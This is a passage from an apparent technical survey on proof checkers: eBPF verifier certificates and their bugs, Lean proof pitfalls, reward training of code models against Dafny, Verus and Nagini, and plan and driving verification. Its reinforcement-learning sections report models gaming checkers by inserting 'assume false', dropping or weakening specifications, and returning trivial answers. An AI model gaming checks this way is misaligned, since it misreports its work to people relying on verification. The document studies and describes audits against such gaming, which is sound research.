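Sun reports that, with BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected (79%). When Starovoitov (2025), a kernel maintainer, asked why the public collection held about three times as many files, Sun explained that many came from the same source code compiled with different settings. He had kept only those that led the verifier through a different analysis. Cai and colleagues later ran all 1,588 files in the collection, and 1,226 (77%) loaded, so the duplicates make little difference to the success rate.

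How many different problems the collection contains is less clear. Starovoitov had looked through many of the failures and found that lots of them were similar. He asked for a classification, but Sun had only a rough list of error messages, and one message can have many causes. The collection contains only rejected programs, so 79% is the share of failures that BCF repaired, not the verifier's coverage of eBPF programs in general.

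Checking a proof at loading time is mostly fast. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the kernel checked 98.6% of the certificates in about 12 to 13 millionths of a second each. Sun's proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. These figures exclude the time the solver needs to find a proof. Sun's checker adds about 5,000 lines of code to the kernel. A solver has more than 500,000, but it can stay outside the kernel because nobody has to trust it.

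#### Replacing the search altogether

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes a design closer to the original method. The certificate supplies all the loop invariants and relations between values that the proof needs. The kernel checks that each invariant holds on entry, still holds after a pass through the loop, and justifies each memory access, much like the added line in the counter loop. In VEP, a system by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers write annotations instead, and the compiler translates them into a form that a small checker can handle.

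Fink's prototype covers only part of eBPF so far. It seems to do best on large programs, where the existing verifier has to explore many paths and loops. Its central difficulty is the safety policy, which must cover every kind of instruction, pointer, helper function and kernel resource, and must change as eBPF changes. BCF avoids this problem by letting the existing verifier decide what needs proof, but its acceptances then depend on both the existing verifier and the new checker.

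### Bugs in a "sound" checker

Even if a method is sound, a program that carries it out can have bugs. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker when they set out to verify it. Some were ordinary programming errors, such as writing past the end of an array, but others let the checker accept false proofs.

One faulty rule replaces "`y` × `a` is less than `x` × `a`" with a statement that needs no multiplication: `y` and `x` differ, `a` is not zero, and `y` is less than `x` exactly when `a` is positive. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but computer numbers have a fixed size. A signed 8-bit number goes up to 127 and then wraps around to −128. If `y` = 64, `x` = 0 and `a` = 2, then 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the original comparison is true. The replacement is false, because `a` is positive but 64 is not less than 0.

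Under the rule, a true statement is therefore equivalent to a false one, and anything follows from that contradiction. Cai and colleagues used the rule to build a 13-step certificate that "proves" any condition impossible, whatever the program does. They also loaded forged certificates into a real kernel with BCF's checker, which accepted them. Sun's proposal turns the feature on only for privileged users, which limits who could exploit the flaw.

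In a simpler bug, the checker accepted the stated conclusion of two kinds of step without checking it. Such steps are common in valid certificates. They made up 7.2% of the steps in BCF's own evaluation, and the 33-step proof above contains at least one. Sun had tested the checker on proofs from cvc5, but valid proofs could hardly reveal this bug because their unchecked conclusions were true, so finding it required testing with false proofs.

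#### Verifying the checker

Cai and colleagues built Keel to replace BCF's checker, and they proved it sound. They first wrote the checker in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. For each of its 50 rules, they proved that any conclusion the rule adds follows from the condition under test. If the last conclusion is "false", the condition can never hold, because a true condition cannot lead to a false conclusion. They could not prove this for the product rule until they added a missing requirement that the numbers have enough bits to hold the product.

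Lean cannot run inside the kernel, so they also wrote the checker in a small subset of C. They proved that the C version accepts only what the Lean version accepts, handles memory safely, and finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. Without the time bound, an attacker could freeze the kernel with a small certificate that takes very long to check.

The repairs did not reduce coverage in the tests. Keel and BCF's checker gave the same verdict on all 1,588 program files, and Keel accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker had rejected. Keel was 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel, though it used slightly more memory.

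This approach required long proofs. The checker is about 6,600 lines of C, and the two proofs that connect the C to the Lean version run to more than 65,000 lines, or about ten lines of proof for each line of code. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems, and the AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped develop the proofs and the checker. The tools also compared BCF's code with the new specification, and people confirmed each bug by other means. Lean checks the proofs, so relying on them does not require trusting the tools.

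#### What remains in the trusted base

Keel makes the trusted base smaller, but Cai and colleagues list the parts that must still be trusted: the eBPF verifier that writes the conditions, their definitions of computer arithmetic and of the C subset, their description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. If the verifier writes the wrong condition, Keel will check the proof correctly, but against that wrong condition.

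The verifier is the largest worry on this list. Lyu describes Veritas, a tool that generates test programs and compares the verifier's verdicts with a precise specification of safety. Veritas found 13 bugs in the verifier, unrelated to those in BCF's checker. Some would let an attacker gain privileges or read secret data. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* describes Agni, which turns the verifier's C code into logical formulas and checks whether its value tracking is sound. The kernel's developers now run Agni in their routine tests. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes an effort to verify another eBPF checker, part of a toolkit for fast packet handling.

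These bugs are a good reason not to assume that a checker described as "sound" really is, but they don't make an exact checker equivalent to a learned one. Each bug was a specific mistake in a known place, and correcting it fixes that problem for every later certificate. A learned checker's errors have no such location, so retraining may remove some and introduce others. However, finding the bugs took people who deliberately tried to prove the checker wrong, and until someone has tried that, "sound" describes only what the designers intended.

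### What Lean checks in mathematics

Mathematicians use Lean for the same reason Cai and colleagues did. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, checks that every step follows from the rules. As in proof-carrying code, the proof can come from any person or program.

An accepted file may still not contain a valid proof. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing argument and fill it in later. An author can also add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom makes everything provable, like the faulty rule for products. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore requires both that the kernel accept the proof and that a list of everything the proof assumes pass a check. The list must contain no `sorry` and no axioms other than Lean's three standard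 ones and any that the author has openly declared. Keel's main theorems pass this test using only the three standard axioms.

Neither check establishes that the statement means what its readers think. In proof-carrying code, software derives the formula from the program, but in mathematics a person or a model has to translate an idea into Lean, and no procedure can compare the two. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Similarly, if a mistake in a definition makes a hard theorem's conditions impossible to meet, the theorem becomes trivial, and the kernel will accept the trivial proof. Readers therefore have to check the statement and every definition it relies on, though they can skip the proof.

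#### Three results from autumn 2026

AI systems have made formal proofs much quicker to produce. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) covers the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean existed the next day.

Two proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, show why readers still need to look at the statement. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced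 Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The later theorem is stronger, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. A headline such as "computer-checked proof of Navier–Stokes blowup" fits both, and only the formal statements show which one a given file proves.

Readers may also want to know why a theorem is true, and a formal proof may not make that clear. When an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, Lean certified the proof. Human experts then worked through it until they understood it, as Scott Aaronson describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

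The dates show that the leading laboratories can now produce formal proofs quickly. They are weaker evidence about the total resources required, since such results can take enormous amounts of computing. OpenAI's work on fluid flow used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Live Science.

### A compiler proof in four days

A smaller project better shows what one researcher can do with a commercial tool. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proved part of the CertiCoq compiler correct. CertiCoq translates programs from the language of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, into C or WebAssembly.

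The proof covers a step that gives every intermediate result a name. For example, `f(g(x))` becomes "let `a` be `g(x)`, then compute `f(a)`". The theorem is that a program still produces the corresponding result after this change. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related step. One researcher had tried to prove this step by hand but gave up because the proof was too complicated and took too much time.

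The new proof took about 96 hours of elapsed time, measured from the dates on which the work was saved. Paraskevopoulou puts its length at 7,800 lines in one place and about 6,000 in another, and gives 5,300 and 4,200, respectively, for the earlier human proof. By either count, the AI's proof is over 40% longer. The extra length matters little for checking, because Rocq checks every line, but it could matter to the people who maintain the proof.

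People set the goal, gave high-level guidance, occasionally explained a piece of reasoning in ordinary language, and reviewed the results, but they wrote no Rocq proofs by hand. Claude Code had the earlier human proof as a template, which probably helped a lot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can adapt a known technique to a new case, but weaker evidence that it could have found the technique itself.

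The earlier proof also covered programs that run forever, but Claude Code proved with a counterexample that the proof's method for them would not carry over. The counterexample was more useful than an unfinished proof, which would have left open whether the method was wrong or the model had failed to make it work.

As a result, the new theorem covers only programs that finish. The version for whole programs is also limited because it counts any two functions as matching results. It guarantees the right number when a program's result is a number, but when the result is a function, it guarantees only that the compiled program also returns a function. Readers who need to know what that function does must use the more technical main theorem.

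## Does training against a program verifier raise the share of code it accepts?

The AI systems that wrote the proofs in Lean and Rocq used a checker while they worked on a task. A developer can also use the checker's verdicts as a reward during training, so that the model learns to write code the checker accepts. Several studies have tried this with Dafny, a programming language with its own checker; Verus, which checks Rust programs; and Nagini, which checks Python programs.

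### From a program to proof obligations

The author of a program for one of these tools supplies code, a specification and annotations, which are extra facts that help the proof and have no effect when the program runs. This search routine, adapted from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, contains all three:

```
find(a, x) returns i
    ensures: i is between 0 and the length of a
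    ensures: if i is below the length of a, then a[i] = x
    ensures: no element before position i equals x

    i = 0
    while i < length of a:
        invariant: i is between 0 and the length of a
        invariant: no element before position i equals x
        if a[i] = x: return i
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

The three "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold when the routine returns, and here they make up the whole specification. The two invariants are annotations. From all of this, the tool derives a list of proof obligations, statements that together guarantee the specification:

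- *Safety:* the read `a[i]` stays inside the array.
- *Invariants:* each invariant holds when the loop starts, and a pass through the loop preserves it.
- *Termination:* the number of positions left to search falls on every pass and cannot go below zero.
- *Postconditions:* all three hold at both places where the routine returns.
- *Preconditions:* a routine that calls another must meet the other's conditions on its inputs. This one calls none.

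The tool passes the obligations to a solver, which tries to prove each one by ruling out all values that would make it false.

If we delete the second invariant, the program behaves as before, but the tool can no longer prove that no earlier element equals `x`. This is because it depends on the invariants for everything that happened on earlier passes. It in effect abstains, reporting an unproved postcondition just as it might for a wrong program.

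Verus and Nagini require more than Dafny does. Verus has to rule out overflow in Rust's fixed-size integers, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. Nagini requires a specification of which objects in memory each routine may read or change.

### Acceptance rates without special training

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define "vericoding" as writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and tested nine general-purpose models on most of those that passed quality checks. A model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

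| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Some of these accepted programs met specifications that were not what the benchmark's builders intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of them by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

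These rates are from September 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since. At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of the tasks taken from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on their own selection from DafnyBench. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the later one allowed up to 20 turns per task. Still, special training is not the only way to raise acceptance.

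### Giving credit for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues trained open Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on two tasks. In *annotation repair*, the model receives a correct program without its annotations and must restore a proof. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and must write both the program and the proof. In both tasks, the model can run the checker, read its messages, run the program and submit several times, and its best submission counts.

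The model attempts each task four or eight times, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above their average. If the reward were 1 for a full proof and 0 for anything else, the model would learn nothing from a task on which every attempt failed, because all the scores would be equal. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the obligations that the checker could prove.

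Before the model starts, their system counts the obligations of each kind in the task. If a task has *N* obligations of one kind and the checker reports *e* failures of that kind, the score for that kind is (*N* − *e*)/*N*, or zero if there are more failures than obligations. The *obligation ratio* is a weighted average of these scores over the kinds that occur in the task. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety 0.5 each, and invariants and termination 0.25 each. In annotation repair, invariants have the highest weight.

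Suppose a code-generation task has three postconditions, two safety obligations and nothing else. The checker proves both safety obligations but fails on one postcondition:

(1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.78

A full proof has a ratio of 1 and earns a bonus of 2, for a total of 3, so finishing a proof is worth far more than adding one more obligation to an unfinished one. Because the system fixes the counts in advance, the model gains nothing by adding a trivially true invariant.

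In one annotation-repair task, the program correctly uses a counter to decide whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Its code never changed, but the reward rose as the model revised the annotations over four submissions. The first included the claim that the counter never exceeds 1, which is false if the value occurs twice, and scored 0.33. The second replaced this with an invariant linking the counter to the program's answer and scored 0.67. The third reached a ratio of 1.0, but an assertion the model had added was still unproved. The fourth added the fact that the first `i` elements of the array are the whole array when `i` equals its length. Dafny could then verify the program, and the score rose to 3.

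#### Hidden probes

The specification does not cover the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take these facts from an existing proof that is not shown to the model. They insert each fact into the model's program as an assertion and run the checker to test whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it.

Inserting the probed fact as a loop invariant would let the checker assume it at the start of each iteration while proving that the iteration preserves it, so the probe would help to prove itself. In a test on programs whose annotations were all vacuous, most probes inserted this way passed. With separate assertions, the pass rate was about a third as high.

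They also drop every probe that the checker can prove without annotations. This removes about two thirds of the candidates on DafnyBench and leaves most of its tasks with no probes, so the probes can have had little influence on the results there.

### Stopping the model from changing the question

Philipp's agent told GNATprove to assume steps it could not prove, even though the agent had not been trained on GNATprove's verdicts. Rewarding acceptance would further encourage such shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues audit every submission in two ways. One check extracts the specification and compares it with the original, ignoring differences such as layout. The other looks for commands that make the checker accept something without proof, excluding any that the task's author put there.

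| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification intact | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the checker, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Contains a forbidden assumption | −2 or lower |

One DafnyBench task is impossible because it requires an integer whose square lies strictly between two inputs, which may be 4 and 8. The model worked out that no such integer exists and inserted `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything. Dafny accepted the program, but its score after the audit was −3. In another case, the model submitted an almost empty program without the specification. Dafny accepted that as well, and the score was −0.6.

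Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model's size. With training, the largest model's failure rate fell to almost zero. The audit's comparison of specifications should be hard to evade because it checks them against an exact original. Its search for forbidden commands catches only those on its list, so the failure rate could be low even if a model uses a trick that the list omits.

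### How far acceptance rose

For code generation, Ma and colleagues add a second model, the *proof specialist*, which they train to repair annotations and then freeze. Whenever the main model submits a program, the proof specialist replaces the program's annotations with its own, and the system keeps the better of the two scores. A correct program with a poor proof can therefore still receive the full reward.

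The table shows results for the 35-billion-parameter model on tasks it had not trained on. SWE-Proof, which uses Nagini, has much longer specifications than DafnyBench. The last three rows cover versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. Ma and colleagues kept these versions out of training entirely.

| Tasks | Code generation, before → after | Annotation repair, before → after |
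|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 66.1% → 93.5% | 67.4% → 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof | 56.3% → 100% | 3.1% → 68.8% |
| HumanEval in Dafny | 67.9% → 92.4% | 54.5% → 70.0% |
| HumanEval in Nagini | 40.7% → 54.4% | 23.1% → 36.4% |
| HumanEval in Verus | 17.2% → 36.6% | 9.5% → 13.1% |

The Verus result for code generation is the most surprising, because the model had trained only on Dafny. Its acceptance rate more than doubled, even though 70% of its turns contained no action the system could carry out. The Verus gain on annotation repair and both Nagini gains were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

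The absolute figures are probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues evaluated each model on the test tasks every five training steps and reported the best result. The 56.3% reported for SWE-Proof also doesn't fit the stated code generation test set of 109 tasks, since no whole number of successes out of 109 gives that percentage. A sample of 16, 32 or 48 tasks would fit, so the perfect score may rest on fewer tasks than stated.

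Smaller models gained less. On DafnyBench code generation, the smallest model went from 13.9% to 27.0%, and the three middle sizes all finished between 50% and 54%. Models below 35 billion parameters were too weak for SWE-Proof annotation repair, and none got past 3.4% even with partial credit during training.

#### Comparing rewards

Ma and colleagues also trained both the large model and the specialist with a pass-or-fail reward instead of partial credit, and kept everything else the same. On DafnyBench code generation, the large model scored 88 of 124 programs (71.0%), compared with 116 under partial credit. On annotation repair, the two rewards gave almost the same result, at 97 and 99 of 129.

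They explain the large gap by noting that the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt in a group fails. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why annotation repair showed no such gap. The untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks, so all-failure groups should have been about equally common, unless its failures in code generation were concentrated on fewer problems. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one training run per reward.

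Training the model to imitate the benchmark's own solutions worked worst, lowering acceptance from the untrained model's level to 53.2% on code generation and 60.9% on annotation repair. Ma and colleagues suggest that a finished proof shows what success looks like but not what to try when an attempt fails. The reinforcement-learning runs fit this idea. Among SWE-Proof code-generation tasks where the first submission failed, the share that the model eventually solved rose from 28% early in training to 89% late.

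### Do proofs about a stand-in improve the real patch?

SWE-Proof builds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems that users reported in Python projects. For each problem, SWE-Proof adds a specification for a separate Nagini program, which models the behaviour that a repair should produce. So when Nagini accepts the program, its proof covers only that program and not the project's own code.

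Ma and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the model had to submit both the stand-in with its proof and a patch to the project. They used Nagini to check the stand-in, and the project's own tests, which were hidden from the model, to check whether the patch resolved the problem.

| | Patch passed, start → best | Stand-in accepted, start → best |
|---|---|---|
| With the proof specialist | 59.6% → 72.5% | 76.1% → 88.1% |
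| Without it | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.4% → 89.9% |

With the specialist, both rates rose steadily over the eight rounds of testing. Without it, the share of successful patches went up and down with no statistically significant trend (*p* = 0.67), and by the last round it was back to 63.3%.

The experiment does not establish that proving the stand-in helps the model write the patch. The reward also included the results of the tests for each training problem, with a bonus of 3 for a patch that resolved it. The model could have learned to write better patches from the tests alone, and there was no run without the stand-in for comparison. The run without the specialist is also evidence against a close link between proving stand-ins and writing patches that pass. In its last round, Nagini accepted more stand-ins than in the run with the specialist (89.9% against 87.2%), but the share of patches that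 passed was nine percentage points lower.

The specialist never edits the patch, so it can only help indirectly, perhaps by leaving the main model more turns for the project itself. Each configuration was run only once, and the two started from different versions of the model, so the difference between them may not be repeatable.

### When the specification is too weak

The audit ensures that a specification stays the same, but it cannot measure the specification's quality. Two other studies show how much that quality matters.

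In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), the model itself writes the specification. It receives a Dafny program and must add preconditions, postconditions and invariants that Dafny can prove. The model was first rewarded for text that compiled and passed the checker. The acceptance rate climbed, but the specifications became steadily weaker, because the model left out whatever it could not prove and kept claims that were trivially true. For example, for a routine that returns the larger of `a` and `b`, "the result is at least `a`" is true and easy to prove, but a routine that always returns `a` also satisfies it.

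Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The new specification must allow every input the reference allows, and its postconditions must imply the reference's for those inputs. Dafny can check both conditions. In the example, "at least `a`" does not imply "at least `b`", so the weak specification earns no extra reward. With this change, acceptance fell slightly and the specifications became much stronger.

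The final version of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, produced specifications that Dafny accepted for 14.0% of a harder set of programs, each combining several functions, compared with 8.3% after imitation training alone. The method needs a reference specification for every training program. Other AI models wrote the references used here, so matching one does not guarantee that a specification is complete. However, the reward allows the model to improve on its reference. For about 8% of the programs, at least one of 128 samples contained a meaningful new postcondition.

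*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming puzzles that Bursuc's team had translated into Dafny. The specifications were fixed, but many were weak from the start. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny accepted it and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on unseen puzzles rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at its best point, which means that Dafny accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs at that point.

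The improvement looked much less impressive when Tan read some of these programs. One puzzle about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Neither program broke a rule, and the constant 0 would also have passed Ma and colleagues' audit and received full marks under their reward.

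Tan then used a language model to screen all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for weak specifications, leaked solutions and trivial problems. About half passed, and on these the average reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so loopholes do not account for the whole difference. It removed about a third of the tasks that came from DafnyBench, which suggests that some of the 93.5% in Ma and colleagues' main result may also be programs that met weak specifications.

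A larger model, with 30 billion parameters and up to four attempts per task, did better on the filtered set, where the share of tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. It received error messages after each failure but seldom used them. In the logged test episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt.

### Training only on what the checker accepts

A reward based on comparison has another problem when the checker is incomplete. If a correct program fails to get a proof, its score is below average, so training discourages the program along with the missing proof. Wilf and colleagues avoided this by training only on programs that Verus accepted and ignoring the rest. (The theory of wrong and missing rewards comes later.)

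Their system also makes its own training tasks. A model with 3 billion parameters tries ten times to write a program for each specification, and the share the verifier accepts measures the specification's difficulty. A second model receives example specifications labelled from easy to impossible and writes new ones at a requested level. The first model then trains on its accepted solutions, and the cycle repeats.

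After training on specifications translated from Dafny, the model solved 25.3% of a separate set of basic programming tasks on the first try, compared with 11.0% for a model trained the same way but without new specifications. On the Verus version of HumanEval, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%.

Wilf and colleagues also removed the checker and trained on every solution, right or wrong. The rate on the basic tasks fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, so the extra training helped only if something filtered out the bad solutions. However, a model trained only on accepted programs learns mainly from the kinds of correct program that Verus can already handle.

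### Better programs, or the same programs in a more provable form?

An acceptance rate can rise because more programs are correct or because the checker accepts a larger share of the correct ones, which is higher coverage. The main code-generation result on DafnyBench, a rise in acceptance from 66.1% to 93.5%, fits either explanation. If 95% of the model's programs were correct both before and after training, coverage rose from about 70% to 98%. If the checker accepted every correct program throughout, coverage stayed at 100% and the whole increase came from more programs being correct.

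Annotation repair gives the clearest evidence that form affects acceptance. The programs are already correct and the model may not edit them, so the acceptance rate equals coverage, the share of correct programs the verifier accepts. With training, it rose from 67.4% to 76.7% on DafnyBench and from 3.1% to 68.8% on SWE-Proof. A model can therefore learn to make existing correct programs decidable for the checker, at least by adding annotations.

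The specialist's results in code generation support the same conclusion. Over 1,589 test episodes on DafnyBench, the checker accepted 61.9% of the main model's own submissions and 72.3% when the specialist's versions counted too. The specialist almost never changed the code itself, so nearly all of these additional programs must have already met their specifications. In about one episode in ten, the main model had written a correct program and lacked only a proof, which the specialist supplied. Bursuc and colleagues likewise found that models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs.

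Some of the gain fits neither explanation. On the three HumanEval sets, the untrained model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of episodes, while the trained model always submitted something. The trained model also stopped rewriting specifications it had to leave unchanged. These improvements in following the rules of the exercise would raise acceptance even if the model's programs and proofs were no better.

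An experiment could separate the explanations by judging programs without relying on the proofs that came with them. The untrained and trained models would write programs for the same specifications, and the experimenters would remove all the annotations. They would run each program on many inputs to find the wrong ones, and a stronger prover or a person would try to prove the rest correct. This would give an estimate of each model's share of correct programs, and dividing the model's original acceptance rate by that share would give its coverage. Some programs would remain undecided, but the estimates would be close if there were few of them.

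A second step could show whether the code itself had changed, for example by using the one-step countdown loop instead of the two-step one. One fixed prover would annotate the correct programs from both models. If the prover succeeded more often with the trained model's programs, that model would have learned to write code that is easier to prove. If it succeeded equally often with both, any rise in coverage would have come from better annotations. Ma and colleagues logged every submission's text and verdict, so they could do much of this without training another model.

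## Can plans and agents' actions be made checkable?

A program checker can rely on the definition of the programming language, which specifies what every instruction does. No comparable definition exists for driving a truck or cancelling a flight, so before a checker can judge a plan, somebody has to write a model of the world that specifies what each action requires, what it changes, and what else might happen in the meantime. The model becomes part of the trusted base, so if it is wrong, a sound checker can accept a plan that fails.

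### Checking a delivery plan

Researchers often write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the possible actions, and another gives the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that delivers a package to London. Suppose the truck and the package both start in Paris:

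| Action | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Truck and package are in the same city | Package is in the truck |
| Drive to London | Truck is in Paris, and a road connects the cities | Truck is in London |
| Unload the package | Package is in the truck | Package is in London |

VAL, a standard plan validator, runs the plan inside the model. It checks whether each action's requirements hold when that action is due, then compares the final state with the goal, as *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains. The plan above passes. If the truck drives before loading, the plan fails at the loading step because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. If the plan leaves out the unloading, every action works but the package never reaches its goal.

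VAL doesn't need to abstain on a plan like this. The starting state is known, each action has one outcome, and the list of actions is finite, so VAL can determine whether the plan is valid by stepping through the actions in order. But the model doesn't include fuel, so VAL will also accept the plan for a truck with an empty tank.

#### Proposing plans and learning from verdicts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. They proposed that a model generate plans and sound checkers test them, with the checkers' feedback returned to the model for another attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of the block problems when the names were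 disguised, because VAL could reject bad plans but GPT-4 rarely produced a correct one.

Newer language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. Corrêa and colleagues gave several of them 360 new problems and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per problem. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, which few people would check by hand.

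Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL's verdicts as a training reward. They first trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate a conventional planner's solutions, written in a compact notation. After one pass through the data, 51.9% of its plans were valid. The model then wrote several plans for each problem and received a reward for each one:

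| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plan reaches the goal | 1.0 |
| Plan runs but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| Plan has a syntax error or another fault | 0.0 |
| An action's requirements are not met | −0.1 |

The share of valid plans rose to about 80% halfway through this stage and was 78.1% at the end. Two more passes of imitation in the same notation would have given 72.2%. Imitation in the standard notation did best, at 82.9%. The share rose because the model wrote more correct plans, and perhaps fewer garbled ones. The rise can't come from VAL abstaining less often on readable plans, because VAL gives a verdict on every plan it can read.

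Oddly, the reward scheme scores a garbled plan higher than a readable one with a single unmet requirement. Compared with three passes of imitation in the compact notation, training with the reward raised the share of valid plans from 4% to 92% on block stacking but lowered it from 62% to 14% on a parking problem. On two kinds of problem absent from training, every version of the model scored 0%. Its plans mostly met the requirements of each action, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The reward probably did not cause this, since the versions trained only by imitation failed in the same way.

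Someone also has to write the PDDL files. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes training models to write them from a description in ordinary language, with feedback from a planner that has 60 seconds to solve the problem each file defines. A timeout counts as an abstention, since it leaves open whether a plan exists. The files can also be too weak as specifications, a danger Yan and colleagues found in Dafny. If a file omits the requirement that the truck and the package be in the same city, the problem becomes easier, and the planner can't detect the omission.

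### Driving with a verified way out

An autonomous car cannot know for certain what other road users will do next. Pek and colleagues' *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) and later work address this by checking the car's planned movement against every movement that a model allows other road users to make.

Suppose a self-driving car wants to change lanes, and another car is approaching in the new lane at 25 metres per second. The model allows the other driver to brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². Three seconds later, the other car could be anywhere from 39 to 93 metres beyond its present position:

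25 × 3 − ½ × 8 × 3² = 39

25 × 3 + ½ × 4 × 3² = 93

If the lane change would put the back of the self-driving car at 90 metres, the checker can't accept it. A driver who kept a steady speed would only reach 75 metres, so the manoeuvre would probably have been fine. The checker over-approximates the positions the driver could reach, just as intervals over-approximate the values a program variable could take.

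Suppose the model also assumes that the other driver obeys a speed limit of 30 metres per second. The other car can then get no further than about 87 metres, so the checker accepts the position at 90 metres. It accepts the same plan only because of the extra assumption, and the guarantee no longer covers a driver who speeds. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, likewise predicts the legally possible movements of other traffic, allowing for measurement errors.

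#### Keeping the last safe plan

A full check covers every moment of a movement, up to a state in which the car can remain safely. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets out the argument step by step:

1. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop in its lane.
2. It looks for a better movement that would still leave a verified fail-safe plan available at the next planning step.
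3. If the checker accepts one in time, the car adopts it.
4. Otherwise, the car follows the fail-safe plan from the previous step.

By induction, the car always has a verified plan to follow, provided the world behaves as the model assumes. The checker therefore doesn't make the car unsafe, however often it abstains. The planner can also adjust a rejected movement and try again, much as a programmer rewrites code that the eBPF verifier has rejected.

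The calculation has to finish before the next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the checker first computes a rough set of possible positions and then refines it, so more time means fewer false "unsafe" verdicts. But an unfinished check cannot establish safety, because the part it has not examined may contain a collision.

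*Tackling Occlusions* argues that cars will seldom need the fail-safe plan, because the planner already accounts for hidden traffic. Measured rates from ordinary traffic would be stronger evidence than this prediction. The 2018 experiments used a braking rate of 4 m/s² for the fail-safe plan, as a compromise. From 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car braking at that rate stops in 5 seconds and 50 metres. Braking twice as hard would halve both figures but would be much less comfortable. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the checker has to predict traffic for as long as the stop takes, and the ranges of possible positions widen the further ahead it predicts. As a result, the car has to use the fail-safe plan more often.

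### Restricting what a software agent can write

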